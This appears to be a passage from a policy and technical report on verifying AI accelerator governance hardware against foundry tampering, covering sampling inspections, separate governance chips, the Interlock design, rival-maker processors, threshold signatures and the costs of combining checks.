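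Repeating a change 10,000 times doesn't make it easier to detect if the microscope can't show it. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some without random numbers and some without any cryptography. A foundry would then need an undetectable change for each design. But some of the alternatives rely on secrets stored in the chip, and whoever writes the secrets could keep a copy.

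All these advantages disappear if the foundry can alter something that the blocks share. The circuit that collects the random numbers and distributes the licences is safe, because each block checks its own licence without relying on anything outside itself. In the version without random numbers, however, each block has to write to permanent memory, and several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies the high voltage for this, which Petrie acknowledges might be vulnerable. Blocks also can't control a calculation that bypasses them, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every path through the layout passes through several blocks.

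If one shared circuit controlled all the blocks, a tamperer might need only one change, and an inspector who imaged only the blocks would miss it. If altering 100 of the 10,000 blocks were enough, an inspector would have to image 294 blocks for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Before relying on a small number of blocks, inspectors would need to know the fewest changes that could defeat the design, and they would have to examine every shared circuit in full.

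The blocks also all rely on whoever signs the licences, so anyone who stole the signing key could unlock every chip without altering any of them. Petrie would require several parties to sign together and would use different keys for different batches, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock every chip.

### A separate chip for governance

The governance circuitry can go on a separate chip instead of the accelerator. Harack and colleagues conclude that states must either produce advanced chips cooperatively or keep them out of the part of the system that everyone has to trust. A separate governance chip could have a simpler design, larger features and fewer layers. They expect it to be slower, but checking a licence once a day doesn't require much speed.

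Larger features make inspection much easier. Suppose the governance chip measures 25 square millimetres, is made on a 90-nanometre process and must be imaged at 20 nanometres per pixel. At the same microscope speed as before, imaging a layer would take 52 minutes instead of 19 days. The design would also contain fewer trade secrets, and many more companies could make the chip.

Inspectors could then afford a much larger sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered accelerators, they would have to destroy 29,512 accelerators, worth $885 million. If the alteration had to be in a separate $100 chip, they would destroy the same number of those chips, worth about $3 million. The laboratory work would cost about $160 million if each chip took a day at the rate assumed earlier. Inspectors would have to draw the sample before anyone attached the chips to accelerators, then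 guard the remaining chips until they were attached.

The weak point is the connection to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that a separate processor may be easier to disconnect than one inside the main chip. Designers could make the accelerator unable to run without its governance chip, but the circuits that enforce this would be on the accelerator, where the foundry could alter them and inspectors would struggle to see the change.

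Petrie and Aarne's "Interlock" design is meant to avoid this problem. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check the work without trusting anything inside the accelerator. They suggest modifying the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines, and think a third party might be able to do this without the accelerator's manufacturer.

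But the Interlock has to be fast, because accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Harack and colleagues expect simpler chips to lose the most performance when used as AI accelerators or in the hardware that connects them. An old process may therefore be good enough for a chip that holds keys and checks licences, but not for one that inspects all the traffic. If the traffic passes through an advanced chip instead, inspectors have to verify that chip.

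How much buyers would pay is also uncertain. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the tolerable cost increase at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300–$600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively.

### Processors from rival makers

Inspecting the governance chip matters less if no single maker can defeat it. Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing processors from rival blocs. A state could alter its own processor, but the other bloc's processor would still not approve forbidden work, and the accelerator would lock down. This would protect against even one altered chip, which sampling cannot do.

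However, the arrangement gives each maker a veto. During a crisis, one bloc could shut down the other's data centres by making its own processors disagree. Requiring only one approval would remove the veto, but then either maker could let its own side break the rules. Adding a third processor and requiring two approvals would solve both problems as long as only one maker cheats.

| Arrangement | Makers who must cheat to evade the rules | Makers who must cheat to shut down accelerators | Added cost |
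|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| Three, with two votes deciding | 2 | 2 | 15% |

The first two costs are Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures for all the security measures together, and the third assumes that another processor adds as much as the second. The two blocs would also have to find a third maker that neither of them controls. This is more realistic for an older process than for the most advanced ones, because companies in many countries can make chips with older processes.

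With only two processors, the agreement could let the accelerators keep running for a grace period after a disagreement, while investigators open a few of the processors involved. A cheat could put the accelerators to forbidden use for that whole period. If both makers follow the same design, their processors will share its flaws. Two independent designs would avoid that, but they might disagree by accident more often, and each accidental disagreement could look like sabotage.

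Imaging can't solve the problem of a maker secretly copying a key, but splitting the key between makers would. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) covers the broader idea of building trustworthy cryptographic hardware from untrusted components. One standard technique, a threshold signature, divides a signing key so that a set number of processors must cooperate to use it. If each processor generated its own share, a maker who secretly copied one share could not impersonate the accelerator in a location check.

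Duplication costs far more than sampling. Adding 5% to the price of a million $30,000 accelerators costs $1.5 billion, compared with $46 million to $145 million for 1,000 inspections. That money would pay for roughly 10,000 to 33,000 inspections, which would almost certainly find at least one of 1,000 altered chips. If only ten chips were altered, though, the chance of finding one would be 10% to 28%. A second processor is therefore hard to justify against large-scale cheating but may be worth the money where a few altered chips could do serious damage.

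### Combining the checks

The 2026 Oxford survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique is enough, so states would have to combine several. For accelerators, this could mean destructively inspecting a large sample of governance chips and a small sample of accelerators, and buying processors from rival makers only for the data centres that hold the most dangerous models.

Combining checks adds protection only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 30% of useful alterations, and do so independently, all three together miss 2.7%. If they all miss the same alterations, they still miss 30%. Checks that look unrelated can share a weakness if, for example, the foundry supplies the production data, operates the test stations and prepares the layout that the laboratory compares with its images. The neutral verification bodies that Ilhan and colleagues suggest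 would therefore have to take their own measurements and get the layout from the chip's designer.
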